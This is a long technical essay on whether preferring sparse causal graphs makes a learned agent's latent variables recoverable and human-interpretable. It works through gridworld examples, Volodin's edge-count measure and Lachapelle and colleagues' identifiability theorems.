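# Sparse causal structure and human concepts in learned agents

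## Background: causal models, hidden variables and the proposal

A learned agent is a system whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. Many such agents take in raw observations, usually pixels from a screen or camera, and learn to summarise them in whatever internal quantities help them score well. These may not match the quantities a person would use, such as an object's position or whether a door is open. One proposed remedy, which draws on the study of cause and effect, is to prefer the description in which the fewest things directly affect one another when several predict the world equally well. Its supporters expect the variables in such a description to be familiar to people. *CauseOccam* (Volodin, 2021), a master's thesis at EPFL in Lausanne, develops this idea for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards.

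### A player on a grid

In one of Volodin's examples, an agent sees an image of a player on a grid and can press left, right, up or down. Each press moves the player one cell unless a wall is in the way. The image may have thousands of pixels, but predicting what a press will do takes only two numbers, the column x and the row y. The gap is wider in standard test environments such as CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. A CartPole image holds 720,000 values, but four numbers describe the motion.

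The agent never receives x and y. They are latent variables: quantities that nobody hands to the learner but that help to generate what it sees. The game turns them into an image by a rule the learner does not know either, and this rule is the mixing function. An encoder is a learned map in the opposite direction, from the image back to a short list of variables. (Volodin calls it the decoder, because the game has already encoded its state into pixels. Other papers use that word for the mixing function.)

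A mechanism is the rule that sets one variable from its direct causes. The mechanism for the column, x, adds one if the agent presses right, subtracts one if it presses left, and keeps x between 1 and 5. It does not depend on the row, y, or on the up and down buttons. The causal graph has an arrow into the next value of each coordinate from every input to that coordinate's mechanism. This gives six edges, two from the coordinates' own previous values and four from the actions, each of which affects one coordinate. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) write the general form of a mechanism as X_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i), where PA_i stands for the direct causes, or "parents", of variable i, and U_i for random noise that is independent of the noise in every other mechanism.

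These arrows are causal, not just a drawing of correlations, because they imply what happens under interventions, which are changes imposed on one or more mechanisms while the others stay the same. In an example from Schölkopf and colleagues, open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop the rain. On the grid, an experimenter could pin the player to column 3, which replaces the column's mechanism with a constant (a "hard" intervention), or make the floor slippery so that left and right sometimes fail, which alters the mechanism without removing it (a "soft" intervention). Both leave the rule for the row unchanged, so if a model has the right graph, only its mechanism for the column needs to change.

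A world model is a learned function that predicts the next state or observation from the current one and the action. Volodin's has three parts: an encoder that turns the image into variables, a second network that predicts the values of those variables one step later, and a third that turns the result back into an image or a reward. The preference for few edges applies to the second network, where a mask of zeros and ones determines which inputs each variable may use. Training minimizes the number of ones while keeping the prediction error low. The third network prevents the encoder from outputting the same constant for every image, which the model could then predict perfectly. Volodin compares this to closing one's eyes and correctly predicting darkness.

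### What counts as finding the right variables

The diagonal coordinates u = x + y and v = x − y locate the player as exactly as (x, y) does, and every prediction in one pair translates into the other. Predictive accuracy therefore gives no reason to choose between them, but the number of edges in the causal graph does. Pressing right changes both u and v, and whether a wall blocks the move depends on both, so every variable and every action points at both variables. This gives twelve edges for (u, v), compared with six for (x, y). The proposal is to prefer the variables that give fewer edges, in this case x and y.

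The goal is disentanglement, in which each learned variable matches exactly one true latent variable, up to order and rescaling. An encoder that outputs −2y and 3x achieves this, while one that outputs u and v fails even though it loses no information. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) defines disentanglement by the class of transformations allowed for the map from the true variables to the learned ones, which is the mixing function followed by the encoder. The strictest class in common use allows only reordering and rescaling. A looser one lets each variable be transformed by its own smooth invertible function, and a third allows any invertible linear mixture plus a shift, under which u and v would count as a success. So a guarantee that a method "identifies" the variables means little unless one knows the class.

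Identifiability is a property of the problem, not of a particular training run. In *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2026) consider two models that assign the same probabilities to all observations, whatever the actions. The variables are identifiable if any two such models must agree on them up to the stated ambiguity. This definition assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit. A real learner meets those conditions only if its networks are large enough to represent the true model, its data are plentiful, and its optimiser finds the global optimum rather than a local one.

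Two scores measure how close a real learner comes to the true variables and graph. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each learned variable with a different true one, using the pairing with the highest total absolute correlation, and averages the absolute correlations, so it runs from 0 to 1. The structural Hamming distance (SHD) is the number of edge changes needed to turn the learned graph into the true one, and Lachapelle and colleagues divide it by the number of possible edges. The grid has twelve possible edges, so a learner that drew all of them would have an SHD of six, or 0.5 after the division.

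MCC can be high even when an encoder thoroughly mixes the true variables. Suppose an encoder outputs 2x + y and x + 2y. If x and y vary independently and equally widely, its MCC is about 0.89. If the player mostly moves along the diagonal, so that x and y have a correlation of 0.9, the score rises to 0.99 with no improvement in the encoder. Joshi and colleagues derived this effect in general and, in controlled tests, saw encoders that mixed the variables score as high as 0.97. Both scores also require the true variables, which in practice usually means a simulation. When the true variables are unknown, researchers can compute MCC between two training runs with different random starts, as *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) describes. This measures how consistent the runs are, but both can produce the same wrong variables.

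The phrase "the true variables" can be ambiguous. Joshi and colleagues describe an electrical circuit with four measurable quantities: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Two physical laws relate them, so only two can vary freely. A learner would be right to report all four, or to report only temperature and current. Which list is better depends on what it will be used for.

### Where the idea comes from

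The link between sparse graphs and human concepts goes back to *The Consciousness Prior* (Bengio, 2017). The paper starts from a theory in cognitive neuroscience that treats consciousness as a bottleneck, in which attention selects a few items from a large pool and the brain broadcasts them to guide further processing. A conscious thought is then like a sentence, in that it involves only a few variables but can still be very likely true, as in "press right and the player moves one column over". Bengio took this as a clue that the dependencies among high-level concepts should break up into pieces that each involve only a few concepts. The revised version of December 2019 expresses this as a sparse factor graph, in which each piece of knowledge (a "factor") connects only a handful of variables. A "prior" is an assumption that guides learning before the data come in, and Bengio proposed using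 this one in combination with others.

Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, split the idea into separate hypotheses. One is that people can generally put the variables they handle consciously into words. Another is that these variables are often causal, since language is full of agents, objects and actions. A third is that the graph joining them is sparse. Goyal and Bengio did not extend this to everything a mind knows, because much of that knowledge is hard to put into words. They reason from human concepts to sparse graphs, expecting the concepts people talk about to have few dependencies. The proposal for agents infers human concepts from a sparse graph, which does not follow from their reasoning.

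In 2021, Schölkopf and colleagues, including Bengio, set out the aims of a wider research programme called causal representation learning. They objected that most work on causality assumes the variables are already given, as prices and wages are for an economist. A robot that starts with pixels must first discover high-level causal variables from these low-level observations. In their example, a robot finger moves and knocks a cube, which changes many pixels but, among the causal variables, only the positions of the finger and cube. They also warned that the variables a learner can extract, and how fine-grained these are, depend on the interventions and other signals available to it.

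Volodin's thesis appeared the same year. Volodin presents it as an experimental confirmation of one part of Bengio's idea, that simple models of the dynamics lead to interpretable variables. Its only stated prior is sparsity. Lachapelle and colleagues, who also name Bengio's hypothesis as an early inspiration, proved first in 2022 and then in the longer paper of 2026 that a sparse graph is enough to recover the latent variables under certain conditions. In *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) list sparse mechanisms as one of four families of constraint. The other three use side information such as labels or time, compare data from before and after an intervention, or restrict the form of the mixing function. They write that the field has focused more on identifiability than on applications, and their experiments suggest that how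 well a constraint works depends strongly on the task it accompanies, such as reconstructing the image or filling in a masked part.

### Why anyone wants this for agents

Volodin gives "I chose this restaurant because they have vegan sandwiches" as an example of a good explanation. It names one cause, and the listener knows what a vegan sandwich is. We have no similar explanation for the behavior of an agent trained on pixels. Suppose an engineer finds that the agent turned left because its seventeenth internal quantity rose above 0.3. This may be accurate, but it is useless to anyone who doesn't know what that quantity represents. In Volodin's terms, the "referents" of the system's "thoughts" would remain obscure. This matters most where mistakes are serious. Someone deciding whether to let a learned system steer a car wants to know beforehand what it will respond to, but existing methods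 that highlight the important parts of an image have to be reapplied to each new image.

A sparse model would make explanations shorter, as well as helping with their vocabulary. If every variable depends on every other, a full explanation of what an action does has to list them all. If a game ends only when the player's health runs out, and ammunition plays no part, an explanation of the ending can leave ammunition out. Volodin also expects that naming variables would take fewer labelled examples. Once a single variable tracks the cart's velocity, two examples, "cart going left" and "cart going right", would probably be enough to name it. With so few examples of raw images, a learner could instead link the words to some accidental detail of the picture.

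### The argument in five premises

Volodin's argument needs five premises to get from "prefer the graph with the fewest edges" to "we can understand the agent", though Volodin does not lay it out step by step.

1. **Sparsity, with suitable data, singles out one set of variables.** On the grid, x and y have to beat every rival description that predicts equally well, and the diagonal coordinates are only one such rival.

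2. **Those variables are ones that humans recognise.** That only one answer exists is a mathematical fact. Whether people can name it, predict it and use it as they use their own concept is a fact about people, and a unique answer could still be a strange one.

3. **Real environments are sparse in human variables.** Someone designed the grid so that columns and rows would not interfere with each other. A kitchen or a stock market comes with no such promise.

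4. **A trained agent's own computation uses these variables.** Anyone can fit a sparse model to the game that an agent plays. If the agent's network relies on something else, the result is a readable account of the game and no account of the player.

5. **A learner can find the variables at feasible cost.** The sparsest graph may exist and still be out of reach. With twenty candidate causes for a single variable there are already about a million possible sets of parents, and the learner has to search through them while it is still working out what the variables are.

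## Four kinds of sparsity, compared on a gridworld

The word "sparse" has at least four meanings in this field, and the proposal to prefer the description with the fewest edges uses only one of them. The example of the player on a grid is enough to distinguish these four. The grid now has H rows and W columns, with walls only around the outside, and at each step the agent presses one of the four buttons or none. Numerical examples use a 5 by 5 grid.

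Three of the many ways to write down the player's position matter here. The coordinates are the column x and the row y. The one-hot code has 25 features, one per cell, each equal to 1 if the player is in that cell and 0 otherwise. The cell number is a single variable, n = W(y − 1) + x, which counts the cells row by row from 1 to 25. As with the diagonal coordinates, each code translates into the others, so they all predict the game equally well.

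### Four definitions

Activations are sparse when few features are non-zero at any one time. The one-hot code is as sparse as possible by this measure, with one active feature out of 25. The coordinates start at 1, so they are never zero. Sparse autoencoders, a common tool for interpreting language models, rely on this kind of sparsity.

Under sparse mixing, the mixing function makes each pixel depend on only a few latent variables. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (Zheng, Ng and Zhang, 2022) defines this through the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every observed variable with respect to every latent one. A dependency counts if its entry is non-zero for at least one state. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) calls the set of observed variables that a latent variable affects its "footprint", and points out that structure alone cannot separate two variables with the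 same footprint. On a screen with one pixel per cell, the pixel in column 3, row 2 lights up only if x = 3 and y = 2. Every pixel therefore depends on both coordinates, so x and y share a footprint that covers the whole screen. A training penalty on these dependencies differs from the usual penalty on the size of the activations. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) cites a report that the dependency penalty makes training only about twice as slow for large models.

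A sparse causal graph has few edges between one time step and the next. Lachapelle and colleagues record these edges in two tables of zeros and ones, one for the influence of earlier latent variables and one for the influence of actions. An edge is absent if the mechanism doesn't depend on that input in any state. The proposal uses this sense of sparsity.

Sparse change means that few mechanisms differ from one environment to the next. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) states the hypothesis, taken from Schölkopf and colleagues, that only a subset of the mechanisms has changed when the data shift. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) adds that a causal model needs repairs only in the affected parts, while a model that splits up the same distribution in a non-causal way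 may need retraining throughout. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) uses the hypothesis as a prior. Every mechanism has its own probability of shifting in a new domain, and the prior makes the expected value of that probability small. If a second version of the grid game swaps the left and right buttons, only the mechanism for the column changes in coordinates. In the one-hot code, all 25 mechanisms change, because every cell has a neighbour to its left or right.

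### Counting edges

Volodin's measure of complexity is the total number of ones in the masks. With B_i as the mask for the predicted variable i, it is

K(B) = Σ_i ‖B_i‖₀ = Σ_i Σ_j B_ij

Here i indexes everything the model predicts, including the reward and the end of the episode if the game has them, and j indexes the current variables and actions. Volodin offers K as a practical substitute for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, which no algorithm can compute in general.

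The coordinates have the same six edges as before, so K is 6. In the one-hot code, the mechanism for a cell away from the walls needs nine inputs: the cell itself, its four neighbours and the four buttons. Cells along the walls have fewer neighbours, so the total is 9HW − 2(H + W), or 205 edges on the 5 by 5 grid. The cell number depends on itself and all four buttons, so it has 5 edges.

| On a 5 by 5 grid | One-hot code | Coordinates | Cell number |
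|---|---|---|---|
| Features non-zero at once | 1 of 25 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Latent variables behind each pixel | 1 of 25 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Edges between time steps | 205 of 725 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 5 |
| Mechanisms that change if left and right swap | 25 of 25 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 |

K is the total number of edges. Ranking the three graphs by their share of possible edges instead reverses the order, because adding variables in this game increases the number of possible edges faster than the number of actual edges. By share, the one-hot graph is the sparsest at 28%, followed by the coordinates at 50% and the cell number at 100%.

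### Why sparse activations do not make explanations simple

Volodin uses the one-hot code to show that sparse activations are not sufficient for a simple explanation. Pressing right turns one feature off and another on, and which two depends on where the player stands. To describe the button fully in this code, we have to list what happens in each of the 25 cells. In coordinates, the full description is "x goes up by one, unless there is a wall".

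Using fewer features does not ensure that their activation patterns follow the grid's rows and columns. Volodin considers allowing up to two features to be active at once. Seven features then give 28 patterns (7 single features and 21 pairs), so each of the 25 cells can have its own pattern regardless of its row and column. With even fewer features, many have to be active at once, and the representation is no longer sparse.

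Sparse activations are not necessary either. The coordinates are not sparse, and neither are CartPole's four numbers, which are almost always non-zero but still follow a short equation of motion. Volodin grants that sparse activations help when an observation can contain only one of several objects at a time, such as an enemy or a health bar.

More recent experiments support a similar division. In *LpWM*, Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026) trained world models in which roughly 30 to 65% of the features were active. On PushT, a simulated pushing task, these models had planning success rates 11 to 57 points higher than models with dense features when the predictor was of intermediate size, but the advantage disappeared with large predictors. In a navigation task whose zones had different force fields, the pattern of active features identified the player's zone almost perfectly. But when a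 robot arm handled a cube, changes in the pattern mostly followed the arm's motion (a correlation of 0.87) and were almost uncorrelated with whether the gripper touched the cube (0.05). The correlation with touch rose to 0.61 only after Kuang and colleagues added a penalty for rapid changes in the pattern. Sparse activations made prediction easier, but matching them to an event that a person would name required a further assumption about time.

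### A lower count for a worse code

The edge count correctly puts the coordinates far ahead of the one-hot code, but it also puts the cell number ahead of the coordinates, with 5 edges to 6. The mechanism for n is roughly this: right adds one unless n is a multiple of 5, left subtracts one unless n is one more than a multiple of 5, down adds five unless n is above 20, and up subtracts five unless n is 5 or less. The rows and columns are still there, but inside a single mechanism, and K counts only a mechanism's inputs, not what it does with them. The gap widens if the game gives a reward one step after the player stands on a certain cell, because the reward needs one edge from n but two from x and y.

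Volodin presents the cell number on a 2 by 2 grid and proves that the problem is general. In any deterministic environment, if the agent always does the same thing in the same situation, a powerful enough encoder can reduce the count to 3 with no prediction or reconstruction error.

The proof packs the whole state into one number. If there are finitely many states, one can number them. If the state consists of real numbers, a one-to-one map can merge two of them into one, for instance by alternating their decimal digits, so that 0.12 and 0.34 become 0.1324. Repeating this leaves a single variable. To predict its next value, the model unpacks the number, runs the rules of the game for one step and packs the result. The three edges go from this variable to its own next value, to the reward and to the signal that the episode has ended.

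No edges come from the actions, because the agent's fixed habits make the action a function of the state. This part of the result depends on poor data. The data contain no examples of what another button would have done in the same state, so the three-edge model can't predict it. When the agent sometimes presses buttons at random, the four action edges return. The packing still works, and on the grid it gives the cell number again.

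### Ways to rule out the packed code

One could fix the number of variables in advance. Lachapelle and colleagues assume in their theory that this number is known, and they use the true number in their experiments. This is not quite enough on the grid, because an encoder with two outputs could produce n and a constant, still with five edges. When choosing how sparse a graph to accept, Lachapelle and colleagues discard graphs with fewer edges than variables, but a graph with five edges and two variables passes that test. Requiring both variables to vary does work. Each variable then needs at least one parent among the variables, since a player who presses nothing stays put, and each of the four buttons has to affect at least one variable, so any such code has at least six edges. The drawback is that someone has to know the right number is two, which for an unfamiliar environment is part of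 what the learner was supposed to find out.

Lachapelle and colleagues also require the mixing function to be smooth, with a smooth inverse. If the player's position is continuous, this excludes the packed code. No continuous map with a continuous inverse can turn a plane into a line, because removing one point cuts a line in two but leaves a plane in one piece. Alternating the digits of two numbers is discontinuous. But the grid has only 25 positions, and a smooth curve can pass through 25 points in any order, so smoothness does not exclude the packed code in the gridworld example that raised the problem. The requirement also excludes some scenes. Lachapelle and colleagues describe one in which a ball can be hidden behind either a tree or a robot. The image does not show which, so the mixing function has no inverse and their theory does not apply.

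Volodin proposes limiting the complexity of the functions. The encoder and the mechanisms don't contribute to K, although a fixed network size limits how complex they can be. Volodin would have liked to penalise their complexity directly but knew of no measure that was easy to optimise. A measure based on the size of a function's derivatives, for example, would rate a sine wave as simpler than a straight line in places. Volodin instead advises fitting models without the sparsity constraint first, choosing the least complex one that still fits, and then looking for a sparse graph. This helps if the network has little spare capacity, but a network that can model the images and physics of a real game may well have enough left over to number some cells.

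Large grids should make the packed code harder to represent. The rule for the column is max(1, min(W, x + right − left)), where "right" and "left" are 1 if the agent presses that button and 0 otherwise. It bends in two places however big the grid is. The rule for n bends at the end of every row, so the number of bends grows with H. A standard ReLU network computes a function made of straight pieces, and a fixed network can produce only a limited number of them. Volodin concludes that on a large enough grid the model would use two variables rather than one. This is true in the limit, but the grid may have to be very large, since each extra layer can double the number of pieces and ten layers can produce about a thousand. Training might still fail to find such a function, as Volodin expects for the wilder encoders in the proposition, but then the optimiser would explain the result, not the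 edge count.

Volodin also suggests reusing encoders and mechanisms across games. People do not relearn how to see whenever they start a new game, or rediscover that a shooter has x and y coordinates. If a learner had a bank of such parts, reusing one would take only the few bits needed to point to it, while a cell-numbering scheme made for one grid would have to be built from scratch. This is a promising way to shorten the descriptions of familiar variables, but the preference for x and y would then come partly from what is in the bank, and sparsity would no longer be the only prior.

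### How simple the mechanisms can be

The strictest limit would allow only linear mechanisms and leave everything complicated to the encoder. Volodin shows that this fails even in a world of three cells in a row, where the agent can move left or right and stays put if it hits a wall. Suppose the encoder represents the three cells as different lists of numbers, f₁, f₂ and f₃, of any length. A linear mechanism multiplies the current list by a fixed matrix M and adds a list that depends on the action, L for left and R for right.

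Here is a shortened proof. Pressing left in cell 1 or cell 2 leads to cell 1, so Mf₁ + L = Mf₂ + L, and therefore Mf₁ = Mf₂. It follows that Mf₁ + R = Mf₂ + R, so pressing right must also lead to the same place from both cells. But pressing right leads to cell 2 from cell 1 and to cell 3 from cell 2. No encoder, however powerful, can fix this. A single variable with a slightly non-linear rule, min(3, max(1, x + right − left)), can handle the same world.

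The result depends on actions being purely additive. Kuang and colleagues instead give each action its own matrix, which makes the dynamics exactly linear under a one-hot code. For example, the matrix for "right" sends cell 1 to cell 2, cell 2 to cell 3, and cell 3 to itself. They prove that this kind of code can approximate a wide class of continuous systems to any accuracy, though the number of features needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the dimension of the state. On the 5 by 5 grid, every mechanism in the one-hot code is linear once the action is known, but the code still has 205 edges, compared with six for the coordinates, whose mechanisms are nonlinear only at the walls.

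## When a sparse causal graph fixes the hidden variables

The case for sparse models depends on sparsity singling out one set of hidden variables. Earlier work relied on statistical independence instead. Researchers assumed that the hidden variables carry no information about one another and looked for an encoder whose outputs are also independent. This method identifies the variables when the mixing function is linear, with one exception, but fails when the function can be any smooth map, as it must be for images.

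### Why independence is not enough

Two independent Gaussian variables with equal variance form a round cloud of points. If the axes are turned by any angle, the new coordinates are again independent Gaussians, so the original axes cannot be identified from the data. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains that this ambiguity disappears in linear models if the variables are not Gaussian. For example, two independent variables spread evenly between 0 and 1 fill a square. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, a point at the far end of one axis must be in a corner of the square, which also fixes its position on the other axis. The turned coordinates are therefore dependent. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this dependence to recover the original axes.

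With nonlinear mixing, the ambiguity returns and is much worse. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that there are infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted, and showed how to construct families of them. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes an absurd consequence. For any two random variables, one can construct a function of both that is independent of the first. For example, take people's height and weight, and replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. The percentile is spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so it is independent of height, and height and percentile together still determine weight. Height therefore qualifies as a hidden component if independence is the only test, and so does weight if the two variables are swapped.

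A later theorem, which many deep-learning researchers noticed, made the same point for disentanglement. Locatello and colleagues prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that for any set of two or more independent variables with a density, there is a second set with exactly the same distribution in which every variable depends on every variable of the first. For example, if x and y are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, we can build a second pair by stretching each into a Gaussian, turning the axes by 45 degrees, and squeezing each result back into the range from 0 to 1. The point (0.5, 0.5) stays where it is, while (0.9, 0.5) becomes roughly (0.82, 0.82), so a change in x alone moves both new variables. Yet the new pair is also independent and evenly spread. For any image generator that takes x and y, there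 is therefore another that takes the new pair and produces the same images equally often. An encoder that is disentangled for one generator is entangled for the other, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that even infinite data would not help tell the two generators apart.

The theorem covers only independent variables, though *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) states that a similar result is expected for dependent ones. More important here, the theorem concerns collections of separate images, whereas an agent sees images in order and knows which actions came between them. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* uses this kind of extra information. It shows that the hidden variables become identifiable if they are independent given some observed quantity and that quantity changes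 their distributions in enough different ways. This second condition fails in a common case, where actions and past states shift the average of each variable while its Gaussian noise stays constant, but sparsity can make the variables identifiable there.

### The model behind the theorems

Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues published the first version of the theory in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021), and the 2026 paper extends it to many more graphs and distributions. Their running example is a scene with a tree, a robot and a ball. Each object has one hidden variable, its horizontal position. Someone steers the robot by remote control, and the learner sees only the images and the steering commands.

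Every object's next position depends on its current one. The robot can bump into the tree, so the tree affects the robot. The ball can bounce off the tree, and the robot can knock it away, so both affect the ball. Nothing moves the tree. The graph therefore has six edges from one time step to the next, plus one from the steering command to the robot.

In the general model, an image is x^t = f(z^t) + n^t, where z^t lists the hidden variables at time t, f is the mixing function and n^t is Gaussian noise of known size. The theorems rest on these assumptions:

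- The mixing function is smooth and has a smooth inverse.
- The learner knows how many hidden variables there are.
- The hidden variables are continuous, and every combination of real values is possible at every step.
- Given the past and the actions, the hidden variables at time t are independent. No variable affects another within the same time step.
- Actions or past states influence the variables in sufficiently varied ways, a condition that the authors call "sufficient influence".

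Ruling out effects within a time step is easiest to defend when the steps are short. Lachapelle and colleagues point out that no causal effect travels faster than light, but they concede that a slow camera can make two objects appear to affect each other instantly. The third assumption excludes the grid game, with its 25 positions and walls, even though its graph is of the right kind.

### How a sparse graph restricts the mixing

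We can compare the true model with a learned one that fits perfectly by mapping the learned variables to the true ones. The map v passes the learned variables ẑ through the learned mixing function to get an image, then recovers the true variables z from that image. If v only reorders the variables and rescales each one separately, the learner has succeeded.

A perfect fit already ties the two models together. The probability that the learned model gives to its next state must equal the probability that the true model gives to the translated state, apart from a factor that corrects for how much v stretches space:

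p̂(ẑ^t | past) = p(v(ẑ^t) | translated past) · |det Dv(ẑ^t)|

Here Dv is the table of derivatives of each true variable with respect to each learned one. So far v can be any smooth invertible map. To bring in the graph, Lachapelle and colleagues take logarithms and differentiate twice, first with respect to the current variables and then with respect to an earlier action. The stretching factor does not depend on the action, so it drops out and leaves

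Ĥ = Dvᵀ H

H has a row for each variable and a column for each action. Each entry measures how the action shifts the probabilities of the variable's next value. Because the variables do not affect one another within a step, log p is a sum with one term per variable, and each term involves only that variable and its causes. An entry of H is therefore zero wherever the true graph has no edge. The same holds for Ĥ and the learned graph.

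In the robot scene, H has a single column with entries (0, h, 0), since steering affects only the robot. Under the identity, the entry of Ĥ for each learned variable is then h times the derivative of the robot's position with respect to that variable. If the robot's position depends on all three learned variables, Ĥ has three non-zero entries and the learned graph needs three action edges. A learner restricted to one action edge must therefore put the robot's position into one learned variable.

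The theorem for sparse actions generalises this reasoning. If the two models assign the same probabilities to all observations and the actions have sufficient influence, then the learned action graph, with its variables in the right order, contains every edge of the true one. If it also has no more edges than the true graph, the two graphs are identical, and v can mix variables only in ways that the graph permits.

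The sufficient influence assumption matters when one action affects several variables. Suppose a command always pushes the robot and the ball by the same amount. The true graph has two action edges. A learner could instead use the sum and difference of the two positions. The command changes only the sum, so the learner's graph needs one edge, and the sparsest action graph would have the wrong variables. The assumption rules this out by requiring the proportions of the pushes to vary. For example, if a command of strength a moves one variable by a and the other by a², their rates of change are 1 and 2a, which are in different proportions at a = 0 and a = 1. If an action affects only one variable, any effect on it satisfies the assumption. For on-off actions, a companion theorem reaches the same conclusion using the difference the action makes instead of the derivative.

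### Which variables may stay mixed

The theorem specifies exactly which variables the learner may still mix. For actions, Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien (2022) state the rule in *Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*. If the learned variables are numbered to match the true ones, a true variable z_i does not depend on the learned variable ẑ_j whenever some action targets z_i but not z_j. If every action that targets z_i also targets z_j, the theorem allows z_i to depend on ẑ_j.

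Suppose we apply this to the scene using only the sparsity of the actions. Steering affects the robot but neither the tree nor the ball, so the robot's position depends on one learned variable alone. That variable may represent the position on a distorted scale, but it doesn't mix in the tree or the ball. No action affects the tree or the ball, so the actions can't be used to separate them, and the other two learned variables may be mixtures of the tree, the ball and the robot. This is partial disentanglement, because the learner has isolated only one object, and we know from the theorem which one.

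Sparse connections over time provide more. Differentiating with respect to an earlier state, rather than an earlier action, gives a similar identity in which Dv appears twice:

Ĥ = Dv(ẑ^t)ᵀ H Dv(ẑ^τ)

where τ is the earlier time. The resulting rule covers both causes and effects. A true variable z_i may depend on ẑ_j only if z_j has every cause that z_i has and also affects everything that z_i affects. In the scene, the tree affects its own next position and the robot does not affect the tree, so the learned robot variable cannot leak into the tree. The robot's next position depends on its current one and the tree's does not, so the learned tree variable cannot leak into the robot. The same check separates the remaining pairs. If the dynamics are varied enough, the six edges over time disentangle all three objects without any steering commands.

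If the robot now chases the ball, the graph gains an edge from the ball to the robot. The robot and the ball then both depend on all three objects, and both affect the robot and the ball. Because their connections are identical, the theory can separate the tree from the robot and the ball but cannot separate those two from each other. Steering would stop the learned ball variable from leaking into the robot's position, but the rule would still allow the learned robot variable to leak into the ball's position.

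Complete disentanglement follows when no such pair is left. The graphical criterion of Lachapelle and colleagues states this for each variable i as an intersection:

(the causes shared by all of i's effects) ∩ (the effects shared by all of i's causes) ∩ (the variables affected by every action on i) = {i}

This means that no other variable has all of i's connections. The condition holds if every variable depends on its own past and no two variables directly affect each other in both directions. Each variable is then one of its own causes and effects, so another variable with all of its connections would have to be both a cause and an effect of it, which the second requirement rules out.

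Whether a graph meets the criterion depends more on the pattern of its edges than on their number. A graph with only a few edges can fail, while a graph whose variables are ordered so that each affects all those below it passes, even though it has about half of all possible edges. Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien mention a common case of failure, in which one can typically separate an object from other objects but not recover the axes along which its position is measured. When horizontal and vertical position have the same causes and effects, as they often do, a diagonal pair of axes would work just as well.

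### A sparser graph with the wrong variables

The theorems say that the true graph is the sparsest one available if the influences are varied enough. Lachapelle and colleagues also give an example in which a rival has fewer edges over time, and small numbers make it easy to follow. Take two variables that evolve as

z₁' = 0.6 z₁ + 0.2 z₂ + a + noise
z₂' = 0.2 z₁ + 0.6 z₂ + noise

where a prime marks the next value, a is the action, and the two noise terms are independent Gaussians of equal size. One can think of the temperatures of two connected rooms, measured relative to the air outside, with a heater in the first room. Each variable depends on both, which gives four edges, and the action adds a fifth.

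Now describe the same system by the sum s = z₁ + z₂ and the difference d = z₁ − z₂. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives

s' = 0.8 s + a + noise
d' = 0.4 d + a + noise

The sum s and the difference d each depend only on their own past and the action, so their graph has four edges, two over time and two from the action. The new noise terms are still independent, because the sum and difference of two independent Gaussians with equal variance are independent. A mixing function that first converts s and d back into z₁ and z₂ produces the same images. Both descriptions therefore give the same predictions, and a method that prefers fewer edges will choose s and d, which is the wrong description.

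On the grid, sums and differences needed twelve edges, against six for the row and column. Here the same change of coordinates gives a sparser graph because the two variables influence each other equally and their noise is Gaussian and of equal size. Unequal noise would make the new noise terms correlated. Non-Gaussian noise would make them dependent, for the same reason that ICA works in the linear case. Either change would rule out the sum and difference as an equally sparse alternative, but wouldn't show whether a person would find them less natural than the original pair.

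These dynamics violate the assumption of sufficient influence over time. Their table H is the matrix of coefficients, [[0.6, 0.2], [0.2, 0.6]], divided by the variance of the noise, and it is the same in every state. The theorem requires as many independent versions of this table as there are edges over time. There are four such edges here, but a linear system has only one version of the table. Lachapelle and colleagues conclude that linear dynamics are "too simple" for temporal sparsity to disentangle. If the four influences varied separately from state to state, the theorem would apply, and no rival could have fewer edges over time than the true graph.

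Action sparsity alone still rules out the sum and difference here, because the action has one edge in the original coordinates and two in the new ones. Since the action affects z₁ but not z₂, the theorem guarantees that z₁ is recovered unmixed but doesn't guarantee this for z₂. In this example, z₂ is also recovered unmixed if the learned model, like the original, has Gaussian noise of constant size. The map between the models must then be linear apart from a shift, so a second learned variable that contained some of z₁ would share noise with the first, which the model doesn't allow.

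The result therefore depends on whether the learner limits each type of edge separately or only the total. Separate limits of four edges over time and one from the action would exclude the sum and difference. A single limit of five edges would allow them, and minimising the total would favour them. Volodin's measure K is such a total.

The temporal theorem has a second restriction. In its general form, it applies only in trivial cases when a world has no actions and its next state depends only on the current one. A more specialised theorem for Gaussian variables with constant noise lifts this restriction but still requires nonlinear dynamics. In the 2021 paper, Lachapelle and colleagues conjectured that realistic dynamics are complex enough to meet this requirement. This remains a conjecture and needs to be tested in actual environments.

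### Tests on synthetic data

Lachapelle and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data with ten hidden variables, which a random neural network mixed into twenty observed ones. The datasets had either actions or connections over time, but not both. The learner was a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each observation into a few variables and learns to reconstruct it from them. It also learned a probability for each possible edge. Training began with every edge allowed and gradually lowered the permitted number over the first 150,000 of 300,000 steps, to give the rest of the model time to adjust.

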